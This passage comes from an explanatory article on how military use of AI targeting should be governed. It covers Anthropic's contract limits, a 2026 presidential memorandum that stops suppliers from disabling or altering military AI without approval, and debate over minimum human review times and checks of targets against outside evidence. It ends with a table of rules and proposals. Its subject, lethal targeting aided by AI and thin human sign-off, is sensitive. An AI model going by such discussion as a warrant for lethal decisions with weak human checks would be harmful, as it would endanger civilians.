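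Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's would settle how long an officer has to look at a target. Anthropic's limit, as Liang reports it, concerns fully autonomous weapons, so Maven could use Claude to help produce recommendations as long as a person approved them. B.'s procedure would not have crossed that limit. The Pentagon's formula permits any lawful use, and the law sets no minimum review. The dispute was about who may set limits on military AI.

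Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military relies on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

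There is a reasonable case for this rule. An army can't plan an operation around software that a supplier might switch off halfway through, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But the rule also means that a supplier who saw officers approving targets every few seconds could not add a compulsory evidence screen without official consent, though the supplier could still offer one and the Pentagon could ask for it.

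### Whether detailed rules would do more harm than good

Opponents of detailed rules argue that the technology changes too quickly for such rules to keep up. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy may be out of date six months later. This is a good reason not to write a particular kind of model into law, but a weaker reason not to require evidence. The same check, comparing a building with a current map, could have helped before both the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2026 strike in Minab.

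A second argument is about speed. ARI, which favours legislation, accepts that the side which observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage, and that a weapon cut off from its operators may be useless unless it can continue alone. These points are very strong for air defence but seem weaker for strikes on buildings and on suspects at home. By a rough calculation, a 30-minute check of each of the roughly 13,000 American targets in the Iran war would have taken 6,500 hours, or ten 12-hour shifts for about 54 people. The first day would have been harder, because the military reportedly carried out about 1,000 attacks, which would have taken 500 hours to check. But staff can check planned targets before a war begins.

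Ramos gives another reason to vary the rules by setting. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. On a city street, a figure at a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. A law could therefore exempt missile defence, as Beyer's bill does, and still require careful checks of people and buildings.

Secrecy makes rules harder to write and enforce. If a public law listed the evidence needed for a strike, an enemy would learn what to hide. Beyer's bill largely avoids this by requiring a second source without naming one. Enforcement is more difficult because the public can't see the files. Ansari's amendment would add a classified annex to a public report so that members of Congress could read the details. But congress.wiki warns that a similar arrangement in Slotkin's bill could keep important information from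 everyone else.

Rivals may also ignore the rules. The June memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Rounds wants any policy to take their capabilities into account. If a rival's missiles can attack in seconds, a slow defence could get people killed. But a rival gains no comparable advantage from choosing targets carelessly, because hitting a school does not weaken the other side's army. A country can also require its own forces to check targets without waiting for Russia to agree in Geneva.

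A more serious danger is that a precise rule sets the standard too low. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The minimum is intended to prevent rubber-stamping, and five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake in combat. But if Congress applied the same minimum to nominations, B.'s 20 seconds would be four times the requirement, and the army could describe his check as unusually thorough. It is safer to require evidence from outside the system than to set a minimum time.

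ARI argues more convincingly that checks should be added early, because once the forces depend on a system and have changed their procedures to suit it, a new check slows down work that already has a schedule. Horowitz, who was not very worried about the directive, also thinks Congress could make a difference by making the human decision to use force a legal requirement.

The table lists the rules in force and the main proposals.

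| Rule | Force and status | Covers decision support? | Duty to verify each target independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding law | Yes, for any attack | Verification, but no particular source |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon, update overdue | Not directly | No |
| June 2026 memorandum | Presidential order, in force | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | No, only training |
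| UN experts' draft | No legal force, and no mandate for a binding treaty | No, if a person approves each target | None for nominations |
| Senate defence bill | Proposed | Apparently | No, only "appropriate" judgement |
| House defence bill | Proposed | Possibly, through a new directive | Left to the Pentagon |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Proposed, in committee | Probably | Yes, for five years, but loosely worded |
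| British AI policy of 2022 | Government policy | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic's limits | Contract terms that the Pentagon opposed | Not if a person approves | No |
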